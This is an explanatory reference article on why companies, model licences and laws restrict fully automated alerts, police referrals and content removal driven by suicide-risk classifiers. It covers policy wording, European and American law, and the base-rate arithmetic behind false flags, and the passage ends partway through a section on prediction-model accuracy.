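# Why fully automated intervention and moderation based on suicide-risk predictions are prohibited

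## From a risk score to an action: the basic ideas

A suicide-risk classifier is a model that takes text or records about a person and returns a label or score for suicide risk. Researchers have built many of them on health records, social media companies run them on posts, and chatbot companies run them on conversations. Much of their appeal comes from the volume of material to review. NPR (2026) estimated from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, which is more than any team of people could read.

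Company policies, model licences, research ethics statements and some laws broadly forbid or discourage serious action based on a risk score unless a person has looked at the case first. In automated intervention, a score triggers an action towards a person, such as alerting a relative or the police, without a human decision. Unsupervised moderation means removing, hiding or restricting content or accounts based on a classifier's output, also without a human decision.

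Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or contact Samaritans in the UK. The directory Find a Helpline lists services in other countries.

### One message, from text to flag

Suppose someone types only "I can't do this any more". They may be giving up on a training plan or a marriage, or they may be thinking about dying. A friend would ask what they meant, but a classifier just gives the message a risk score.

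Facebook (2018) is the clearest public account of how a risk score is produced, though it is old. The company first tried lists of phrases that experts associate with suicide, but found them inadequate because students exaggerating about homework use words that a person in danger might also use. It then trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, together with its reviewers' decisions about them. The software split each post into chunks of varying length. A chunk got a positive weight if it appeared mostly in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, and a negative weight if it appeared mostly in the others. The software used these weights to score new posts. Later versions added neural networks and also used the comments on a post (a friend's "Are you OK?" counts as a strong sign), the hour and the day of the week. Facebook has since warned that the description may be out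 of date, but the sequence it describes, from text to score to threshold to reviewer, is still the one to keep in mind.

This kind of score measures how closely a text resembles texts that people have labelled as suicidal. It is not the probability that the writer will die. Someone in great danger can get a low score if they write in an unusual way.

A system flags a case when its score is above a set threshold. If the invented message scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags it and one with a threshold of 0.7 does not, even though nothing about the writer has changed. People choose the threshold and adjust it. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifier had sometimes underestimated the severity of content, letting through material it should have blocked, and that it was adjusting its thresholds.

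Six terms describe how well all this works:

- A **false positive** is a case that the system flags as at risk and that is not.
- A **false negative** is a case at risk that the system does not flag.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of people at risk whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people not at risk whom the system leaves unflagged.
- The **base rate** is the share of the screened group that is at risk.
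- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are truly at risk.

Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Whoever has to act on a flag cares most about the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate as well as the software. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a classifier will produce far more false flags per correct one among all the users of a social network than among patients a hospital has just treated for self-harm.

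### Detection and prediction

The word "risk" is used for two tasks. Detection is recognising suicidal thoughts that a text already expresses. Prediction is estimating whether a person will attempt suicide or die by it in a later period. For the invented message, detection means working out what the writer meant by "this". Knowing that is not enough to predict what the writer will do next week or next year.

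In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained two models on posts from a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds. The first detected posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It found 91% of those posts, and 92% of its flags were right. The second used what users had written before any such post to predict who would go on to write one. It found 71% of those users, but only 10% of its flags were right.

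The second model predicted a later post rather than a suicide attempt, so its result is little evidence about prediction in the strict sense. The detection figure probably overstates how well the software works, because most of the harmless posts in the test came from a random sample that excluded posts containing certain phrases, including "I can't anymore". The invented message closely resembles the posts that were excluded. On posts that used the language of suicide without expressing the writer's own suicidal thoughts, the detection model's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.88, which is still good.

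A system can be good at detection but poor at prediction, mostly because the evidence for detection is already in the text, while an attempt depends on things that have not happened yet, such as a quarrel, a phone call or a night's sleep. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. They add that the best guide to future risk is past behaviour, above all earlier attempts and self-harm, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

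The base rate matters too. In the Dutch study, 28% of the posts in the detection test were suicidal, compared with fewer than 4% of the users in the prediction test. Models with access to medical histories also have this problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records or registers, and judged the accuracy too low for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

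Detection is also limited to what people express. Blum and colleagues cite research in which 60% of people who died by suicide had no record of voicing suicidal thoughts, either in their medical files or when an interviewer asked.

The systems that platforms and chatbot companies describe are mostly detectors. A welfare check, in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe, makes sense only if that person is likely to come to harm soon. Anyone who sends one because of a detector's score is therefore treating the score as a prediction of imminent harm.

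### What a flag can set off

The same score can lead to very different actions. The table puts eight of them in rough order of severity.

| Action | Who acts | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | Software | Yes; the user can dismiss it |
| Changing a chatbot's reply | Software | Partly; the user can ask again, but has already read the reply |
| Moving a case up a reviewer's queue | Software reorders the queue, staff read the case | Yes, though a stranger may have read a private message |
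| Hiding or removing a post | Software or a moderator | The platform can restore it, but not the replies it would have drawn meanwhile |
| Suspending an account | Software or platform staff | Usually on appeal, after some time without access |
| Alerting a relative | The company sends the alert, the relative decides what to do | No; the relative cannot unlearn it |
| Sending police | The company passes on the case, police make the visit | No; officers can leave, but the visit has happened |
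| Involuntary hospital admission | Clinicians or officials with the legal power to detain | Discharge ends it, but cannot give back the time |

One example from the top of the table is the helpline banner in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide, and its written protocol adds users who want advice on helping someone else. All of these users may see the banner. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, an Anthropic help page, states that users can dismiss the banner and that their accounts suffer no consequences whether or not they use the resources. Because a novelist who sees the banner loses only a second or two, a company can accept many false positives. The help page also states that Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

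Changing the chatbot's reply is slightly riskier. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings and point towards help, and its classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. But Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may be giving inadequate support by clinical standards. A person who typed "I can't do this any more" and meant it can feel shut out by that response.

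Social media companies have further options because other people see their users' posts. *Suicide prevention*, from Facebook's parent company Meta, describes technology that sorts reports so that staff reach the urgent ones sooner. Under its *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy, Meta removes some content, and it puts upsetting images of recovery behind a warning screen and limits them to adults.

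An alert to a relative involves someone outside the company. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced that Meta would tell parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account about worrying chats with its chatbot, even where the teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) takes the same position and accepts some false alarms as better than failing to alert a parent. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's about its banner, but a mistake does more harm here because it frightens a parent and reveals something the teenager had kept private. For a teenager with a violent parent, the alert could be worse than a visit from the police, which is why the order in the table is only rough.

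Companies have differed most over whether to involve the police. Meta counted more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025 over posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide, and in July 2026 it was building a way to do the same for conversations with its chatbot. OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was working out when it might contact emergency services about a teenager whose life was in imminent danger and whose parents it could not reach. A referral can lead to hospital admission, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear this.

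### Who decides

Between the flag and the action there are three possible arrangements.

Under human review, a person examines each case and can stop the action before it takes effect. Meta promises this for every alert to a parent, but it ties the promise to its work on improving detection, which leaves unclear whether the reviewers will stay once the software gets better. Facebook made a firmer commitment in 2018, when it wrote that its technology would never take people out of the process.

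In another arrangement, the software acts and a person can step in afterwards, usually because someone has complained, as when a user appeals an automatic suspension. How useful this is depends on whether the action can be undone, which the last column of the table shows. A moderator can restore a removed post, but an appeal can't undo a police visit that has already happened.

Or nobody looks. Anthropic's automatic banner works without a reviewer, and so does OpenAI's blocking of replies.

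A single feature can combine these arrangements. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may notify in a crisis. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person face to face. A small trained team then reviews the case, with a target of under an hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice that includes none of the chat. The software therefore warns the user before any person has seen the case, but people decide whether to alert the contact. The feature applies only to users who have turned it on, and NPR found that a new user could set up an account without being told about it.

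OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence towards others, gives the usual reason for human review before action, which is that automated systems may pick up a sign of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and might find, in the example of the six invented words, that the previous forty messages were about a tax return.

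### The argument for the prohibition

That reason does not yet amount to a case for a general ban on acting without review. The full argument has four premises:

1. Many flags are wrong.
2. Serious actions harm people whom the system wrongly flags, and sometimes people whom it rightly flags.
3. Human review prevents enough of this harm to be worth its cost.
4. A general prohibition works better than judging each system on its merits.

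The argument has little force against a helpline banner, because a wrong banner does little harm. It gets stronger further down the table, where mistakes do more harm and are harder to undo.

Someone could accept that flags are often wrong and that police visits can do damage, and still reject a requirement for human review. Reviewers read the same ambiguous words as the software, often without knowing the writer, and may judge them no better. Review also takes time. Even an hour, which is quick for a company, is very long for a person in immediate danger. Review therefore creates its own false negatives, people whom the system flagged but help reached too late. Another critic might accept review as a general rule but object to requiring it in every case, on the grounds that a blanket ban on full automation treats a carefully tested system in a clinic, with staff on hand, like an untested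 one built in a weekend.

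## What policies, model cards and laws forbid

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict what customers may automate with their models, but none of their usage policies mentions suicide-risk classifiers. The policies cover uses ranging from tenant screening to exam marking, so readers must infer from general phrases such as "high-stakes actions" whether a suicide-risk score may trigger an action by itself. Most of the relevant laws are just as general. The main exception is a Californian law that addresses suicide directly, but it requires chatbot companies to respond to suicidal users rather than forbidding them to.

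Some rules forbid a use even when a person is involved, while others allow it once someone has reviewed the case. Model cards and research papers mostly offer advice, and a developer who ignores it may not be breaking any contract.

The usage policies apply to customers, not to the companies that wrote them. A start-up that builds a school-monitoring app on OpenAI's models has to follow OpenAI's policy, but the policy doesn't cover OpenAI's own alerts to parents. Only the law and any promises OpenAI has made to its users limit those alerts.

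### Three company policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The definition of these actions covers any step, from making a decision to submitting a form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to services they depend on. The example areas listed include medicine, education, insurance and law enforcement, but not mental health or content moderation.

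OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, contained a much shorter version of the rule. It forbade automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review and listed thirteen areas. Under that wording, a developer could argue that an automated email to a parent isn't a decision, since the parent decides what to do next. That argument no longer works, because sending an email is a step under the new definition. The definition also mentions safety, which is the purpose of a suicide alert. And because "such as" now comes before the list, a developer can't escape the rule by pointing out that mental health isn't on it.

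OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, which suggests that it thinks the old rule already covered such cases. The old rule may have covered them, but a developer could not have been sure from the 2025 text. The policy still doesn't define "human review". It doesn't specify who should review a case or what they should read, so a contractor who approves each alert after a two-second glance might comply.

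A second ban in the same policy, unchanged since 2025, could apply much more broadly. Customers may never use OpenAI's services to evaluate or classify individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, even with human review, and the examples include "inferring sensitive attributes". Suicidal thoughts are highly sensitive, so on a literal reading the ban covers any suicide-risk classifier that scores people, even one that only advises a psychiatrist.

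That reading is hard to reconcile with the moderation tools OpenAI offers developers. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes one of them as returning a continuous score for self-harm. If the ban covered every such score, developers could not use the tool for its intended purpose. A more sensible reading separates labelling a message from profiling its author. Labelling one post as suicidal would then be acceptable, but combining two years of a user's posts into a personal risk rating might not be. The policy doesn't make this distinction, however. Its ban on profiling also has no exception for medical or safety reasons, although the neighbouring ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools does.

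Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower because it covers only automated decisions, not all actions, and only those with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". It forbids such decisions in high-risk domains unless there is human supervision. Healthcare is one of the examples, but mental health and moderation are again missing. A developer could claim that an alert meant to save someone's life isn't detrimental, though a teenager may consider an alert to their parents harmful. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", since a manager can supervise a system by checking a weekly sample of cases without reviewing each alert before it goes out.

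Google also forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. This matters more for an app that monitors a teenager's messages than for a helpline that scores the messages it receives. Google may make exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Suicide prevention is an obvious candidate, but Google decides whether it qualifies.

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed of the three. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows what it calls high-risk recommendations only if a qualified person has the authority to change them and must "meaningfully review" them before anyone relies on them as advice or uses them to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, plus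 a licence if the law requires one. The person the decision is about must be told that AI was involved.

The medical category includes "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition", as well as interpreting someone's symptoms to triage them. It doesn't mention suicide risk, so a customer could argue that suicidal thoughts aren't a diagnosis and that detecting them doesn't assess a condition. That argument would be weak for a clinic but somewhat stronger for a social network that sorts public posts, because the network isn't offering anyone medical care.

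There is also an exclusion for fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. It doesn't cover a rule such as "alert the family if the score is above 0.7", because although the threshold is fixed, the score is the model's judgement about the individual.

Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the high-risk requirements applied only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a clause in the spring of 2026 that still limited them to "specific consumer-facing use cases". The requirements now cover anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make such a recommendation. A firm that sells suicide-risk scores to hospitals could once have claimed an exemption, but it now needs a qualified reviewer at some stage of the process. Business operations remain exempt only if they don't involve advice or decisions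 about a specific individual.

Anthropic also waives human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, including granting eligibility for a healthcare service. Where the law allows, a model could therefore admit a flagged patient to a voluntary support programme without human review, but it could not turn a patient away without it. This asymmetry seems right to me only in the sense the policy makes explicit, which is that wrongly admitting someone does little harm.

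Some of Anthropic's bans apply even when a person reviews the model's output. Customers may not track people's communications without consent, although ordinary content moderation is exempt. They also may not use the models to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including decisions to investigate or detain. Using a model to recommend sending police to someone's home comes close to this. A welfare check isn't a criminal investigation, but officers sometimes detain the person they came to check on.

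### What the makers of classifiers advise

The company NOPE publishes nope-edge, a small open model that labels the type, severity and urgency of risk in a message. In the model card, NOPE warns developers never to use it "as the sole basis for intervention decisions" and always to have a person review flagged content. Without the review requirement, a developer could combine nope-edge with a second model and claim that neither was the sole basis. However, NOPE doesn't specify that the review must come before the action.

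The model card describes nope-edge as a detection aid, not a predictive tool. But one of its labels is imminence, with values up to "emergency". A developer who sees "emergency" on a screen will probably still take it as a forecast.

The licence doesn't make these warnings binding, though they are worded like rules. NOPE releases the model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, and describes it as free for any use. The terms may have been stricter earlier in 2026, because Featherless' *nopenet/nope-edge* (2026), a hosting company's listing, shows the model under NOPE's own "community license". Someone who connects nope-edge directly to an alert system is ignoring NOPE's advice but isn't breaking the current licence.

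Researchers give similar warnings in their ethics statements. The clearest is in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that came third of 53 on the public leaderboard of a competition to grade suicide risk in posts. It calls the system's outputs "not fit to trigger any action concerning a person" unless a human reads the post. It also cautions against using the scores even to order a queue, because deciding whom to look at first is a form of triage. Most of the company rules are less strict. Under OpenAI's policy, a queue that staff work through would normally count as human review.

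*Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a screening tool for experts and rules out "autonomous decision-making". On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.51 on one set of online conversations and 0.38 on another, which alone would justify that restriction. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results, with an overall score of 98% on Reddit posts, but still says that its models are not intended for direct clinical deployment without human oversight. The test was fairly easy, because it mixed posts from a suicide forum with posts from a forum for teenagers. The warning is also narrower, because it covers clinical deployment and a social network could say that it isn't a clinic.

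*Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) would also require human review, escalation procedures, privacy protection and a clinical trial of the system on new cases before any real-world use. A research paper isn't binding, so these statements are better understood as evidence of which uses the people who know the systems best would accept.

### European and British law

The oldest of the legal rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU, in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, treated this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

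A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the result and demand that a human step in.

Health data gets extra protection, and an inference that someone is suicidal almost certainly counts as health data. The Court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic deserves the same protection as information that states it. A fully automated decision based on health data needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract isn't enough.

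An emergency isn't enough to justify a fully automated decision either. The GDPR lets an organisation use health data to protect the life of someone who is unable to consent, but this ground doesn't extend to fully automated decisions. A company can therefore rely on it to call an ambulance for an unconscious user if a person makes the decision, while a company that leaves the decision to software needs a specific law or the user's prior consent.

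A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells suicide-risk scores could be making the decisions itself if a client follows the scores almost every time, even though the client's staff give the final approval.

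The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain systems as high-risk and puts duties on those who make and use them. One entry in its list covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. This clearly includes software that ranks calls for an ambulance service. It is less clear whether the entry covers a social network's classifier. A post isn't an emergency call, and the network doesn't dispatch anyone, but a system that selects which users to report to the police influences where the police go first.

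For a system that does qualify, the Act requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve every output in advance. A dispatch system that acts immediately and lets an operator reverse the action could comply, even though it wouldn't meet this reference's standard for human review.

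None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the list that includes emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

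The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the main EU law on removing posts. It allows platforms to remove posts automatically, but they must give the user their reasons and disclose whether they used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". The law therefore guarantees human review only after the post is removed, and only to users who complain, which someone in a crisis may not feel able to do. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaints rule.

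The same law requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Attempting suicide generally isn't a crime in the EU, so this duty doesn't normally cover suicidal posts.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, but the tighter limits remain for health data, and therefore for most suicide-risk scores. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on content moderation in February 2024, before that change. Under the guidance, whether the limits on automation apply depends on how the decision affects the user. Removing a video from someone who earns a living from it may be significant enough, while many other removals won't be. The guidance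 is less helpful for posts that matter to their authors because of the replies. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with content that encourages suicide, which gives them a reason to automate more.

### Two American laws

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and limits their use of AI to administrative and supporting work. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk to clients in a therapeutic way. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

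The law also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", with no exception for results that a professional reviews. If suicidal thinking is a mental state, as it is in ordinary English, a therapist in Illinois cannot legally run a suicide-risk classifier over session notes, even as a second opinion. Legislators probably didn't intend this. Oddly, the ban applies where a trained person is most likely to check the result, while a social network that doesn't offer therapy can run the same classifier on millions of posts.

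California's SB 243, by contrast, requires operators of companion chatbots to intervene. It defines these as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Because there are millions of conversations a day, software will have to make most of those referrals. The law doesn't require a human reviewer, and it doesn't require operators to contact parents or the police.

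According to Krishnan and colleagues, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and will require annual reports to the state from 1 July 2027. They argue that a yes-or-no flag does not count as measurement. In their test on 516 Reddit posts that a psychiatrist had graded, OpenAI's moderation tool separated less severe posts from more severe ones well, but it was poor at distinguishing four levels of severity and put too many posts in the most severe level. It is uncertain whether this matters legally. A yes-or-no flag is enough to trigger a referral, and the measurement requirement appears in the part of the law about annual reports, so it may govern only how companies count cases for the state.

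### Three cases

The table gives the most likely result for three possible actions if a classifier flags the message from the previous section, "I can't do this any more", and no person looks at it. The results under each company's policies apply to a system that a customer built on that company's model.

| Rule | Helpline message | Removal of the post | Alert to a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
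| Google's policy | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's policy | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed | Depends on the effect | Probably forbidden without explicit consent or a specific law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Digital Services Act | Not covered | Allowed, with reasons and a right to complain | Not covered |
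| Illinois law | Not covered outside therapy | Not covered outside therapy | Not covered outside therapy |
| California's SB 243 | Required of companion chatbots | Not covered | Not covered |

The helpline message is the easiest case to allow. OpenAI's rule is about high-stakes actions, and offering someone a phone number they can ignore isn't one. A very literal reader could still object, because OpenAI's definition covers steps that materially affect safety and a helpline message is meant to do that. Anthropic's policy exempts general information, and a helpline number is the same for everyone, even if a model chose who should see it. Under the GDPR, the message is harmless enough to escape Article 22, but the company still needs a legal ground for inferring something about the user's health.

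No company policy clearly forbids automating the removal of a post if the removal is treated as routine moderation, and Anthropic's policy even exempts moderation from its surveillance ban. But if the post was a plea for help, removing it hides the plea from friends who might have answered. That affects the author's safety, so OpenAI's definition could apply, even though its list of areas doesn't include moderation. Whether Google's policy applies depends on whether losing a post harms a person's rights and whether social media counts as a high-risk domain. EU law allows the removal but requires the platform to explain it and let the author complain. Those steps would be enough for an ordinary post, but they may come too late for someone who was asking for help.

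An automatic alert to a parent is subject to the most rules. If a school's software sends it, OpenAI's policy almost certainly forbids it, because education is on the policy's list and the alert concerns a pupil's safety. The maker of a family app could argue that such apps aren't on the list, but the argument is weak because the words "such as" show that the list only gives examples. Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review the model's assessment first, and the teenager to be told that AI was involved. The customer would also need consent to monitor the messages. Anthropic accepts monitoring in consumer apps "where a user has opted in", but in a family app it isn't obvious whether that user is the parent who installed it or the teenager whose messages it reads.

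This difficulty is greater under the GDPR. Explicit consent is the most realistic way to make a fully automated alert lawful, and the GDPR generally lets parents consent to online services for younger children. A non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation adds that significant automated decisions should not concern children. The GDPR does not settle whether a parent can consent, on a 13-year-old's behalf, to receiving a report about that child's state of mind.

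## How often a flag is wrong

Even a classifier that is right about nearly everyone it screens can be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens when the outcome it predicts is rare, because a small error rate among the many people who are safe can produce more false flags than there are people in danger. The first premise of the argument for the prohibition, that many flags are wrong, rests largely on this arithmetic.

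### A nearly perfect test

Suppose a system screens a group of people. Multiplying the size of the group by the base rate gives the number truly at risk, and the system flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the people who are not at risk, and that share equals 1 minus the specificity. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value, and the size of the group cancels out:

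Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny used this arithmetic to ask what an almost perfect test could achieve. About 500 in every 100,000 patients in his unit died by suicide each year. He imagined a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, a calculation that Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, retell. For 100,000 patients it works out like this:

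| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 495 | 995 | 1,490 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,505 | 98,510 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 495 of the 1,490 flags, or 33%, are right. Pokorny guessed that a more realistic test would have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. That test would flag 250 of the patients who go on to die and 9,950 of those who don't, so about 2% of its flags would be right.

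Higher sensitivity would hardly help the nearly perfect test. Catching all 500 suicides would add only five correct flags, and the positive predictive value would still be about 33%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help far more, cutting the false flags to about 100 and making 83% of all flags correct. Carter and Spittal's editorial *Suicide Risk Assessment* describes the low base rate as an absolute ceiling on positive predictive value, whatever the method. That is slightly too strong, since the ceiling also depends on specificity. But none of the predictors in the reviews described below comes near 99.9% specificity while still finding a useful share of suicides.

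The same arithmetic explains why "99% accurate" is a poor guide. In Pokorny's unit, software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.5% of the patients. Clinicians can overestimate their own judgment for the same reason. Carter and Spittal give the example of 1,000 people who come to hospital after self-harm, of whom about 17 will die by suicide within a year. A clinician who sends all of them home will seem to have judged correctly 98% of the time.

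### A detector among a million users

Pokorny's example concerns prediction, but detection follows the same formula. MindGuard, a pair of small classifiers from the company Sword Health, is a recent detector with unusually good published results. It labels each message a user sends to a mental health chatbot as safe, as a self-harm risk or as a risk to others. For the test reported in *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the messages. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger model wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for the best general-purpose classifier tested.

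OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group of one million users, that is 1,500 people. A system with MindGuard's rates would correctly flag 1,350 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3.1% of the other 998,500, or about 30,950 people. Only 4.2% of its flags would be correct.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measured result for MindGuard or ChatGPT. The 3.1% is a share of messages, while the 0.15% is a share of people over a week. The more messages someone sends, the more likely they are to be falsely flagged at least once. If mistakes were independent, a user who sent 20 safe messages would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag. Everyday requests would lower the rate of false flags, because a request for a recipe is much easier to classify than the test messages, which came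 from conversations about mental health, where grief and trauma are common topics. MindGuard's rates also combine self-harm with harm to others.

The next table keeps MindGuard's two rates fixed and changes only the base rate. The classifier looks excellent at one base rate and nearly useless at another.

| Base rate | Where the rate comes from | Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Positive predictive value |
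|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week, OpenAI's estimate | 135 | 3,095 | 4.2% |
| 3.7% | Messages in MindGuard's own test | 3,330 | 2,985 | 53% |
| 28% | Posts in the Dutch help forum's detection test | 25,200 | 2,232 | 92% |

The middle row is less reliable than it looks, because 3.7% of 1,134 messages is only about 42, and just half of those concerned self-harm. The labels are uncertain too. The three psychologists all agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but agreement was easy because nearly all of them were safe. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A flag counted as wrong if at least two of the three disagreed with it, and another three psychologists might have decided differently on the difficult messages.

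### What became of people labelled high-risk

Carter and colleagues pooled 70 studies, published between 1966 and 2014, in which researchers followed patients whose suicide risk had been assessed with questionnaires, biological tests or statistical scales. Of the patients labelled high-risk, 5.5% later died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves.

The self-harm figure fell to 16.1% in the better-designed studies. About 16.3% of all patients treated in hospital for self-harm do it again within a year, so a label with that record is almost no help in identifying who will. However, Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, point out that nine of the review's 36 psychological scales measured something else, such as depression, personality or drug misuse. Pooling them with purpose-built tools may make prediction look less accurate than it can be.

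*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) also looked at the people whom the assessments had missed. The 37 studies it covered followed patients for an average of 63 months, during which 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. But sensitivity was only 56%, so 44% of the suicides were among patients rated as lower risk. The newer studies did no better than the older ones.

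*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), by Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, reviewed the kind of machine-learning models that large American health systems, including the military's, were developing. It also simulated what would happen if a whole health system used them. The models were fairly good at ranking patients by risk. But for most models, no more than about 1% of flagged patients died by suicide, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, and the simulations produced a very large number of false positives. Whiting and Fazel report that, across all the models, the share of flagged patients ranged from under 0.1% to 19% for deaths and from 0% to 78% for attempts. With a range that wide, it is risky to quote any single number for "suicide prediction".

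*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) compared prediction methods using 102 models and data on more than 20 million people. Machine learning separated high-risk from lower-risk groups more strongly than clinical judgement did, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the studies that followed whole groups of people over time, 2.8% of those flagged died by suicide.

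### Good ranking, few correct flags

The most recent large review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to prediction. It examined 167 models and concluded that blanket criticism of their performance is not based on evidence. This seems to contradict Spittal and colleagues, who in the same year judged machine learning too inaccurate for screening, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured.

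Seyedsalehi and colleagues focused on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. Researchers usually report it as a C index, the probability that a person who goes on to harm themselves has a higher score than a person who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. When researchers tested models on new data, the median C index was 0.81, about as good as that of models doctors use for heart disease. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 2% of people with a predicted risk of 2% go on to harm themselves.

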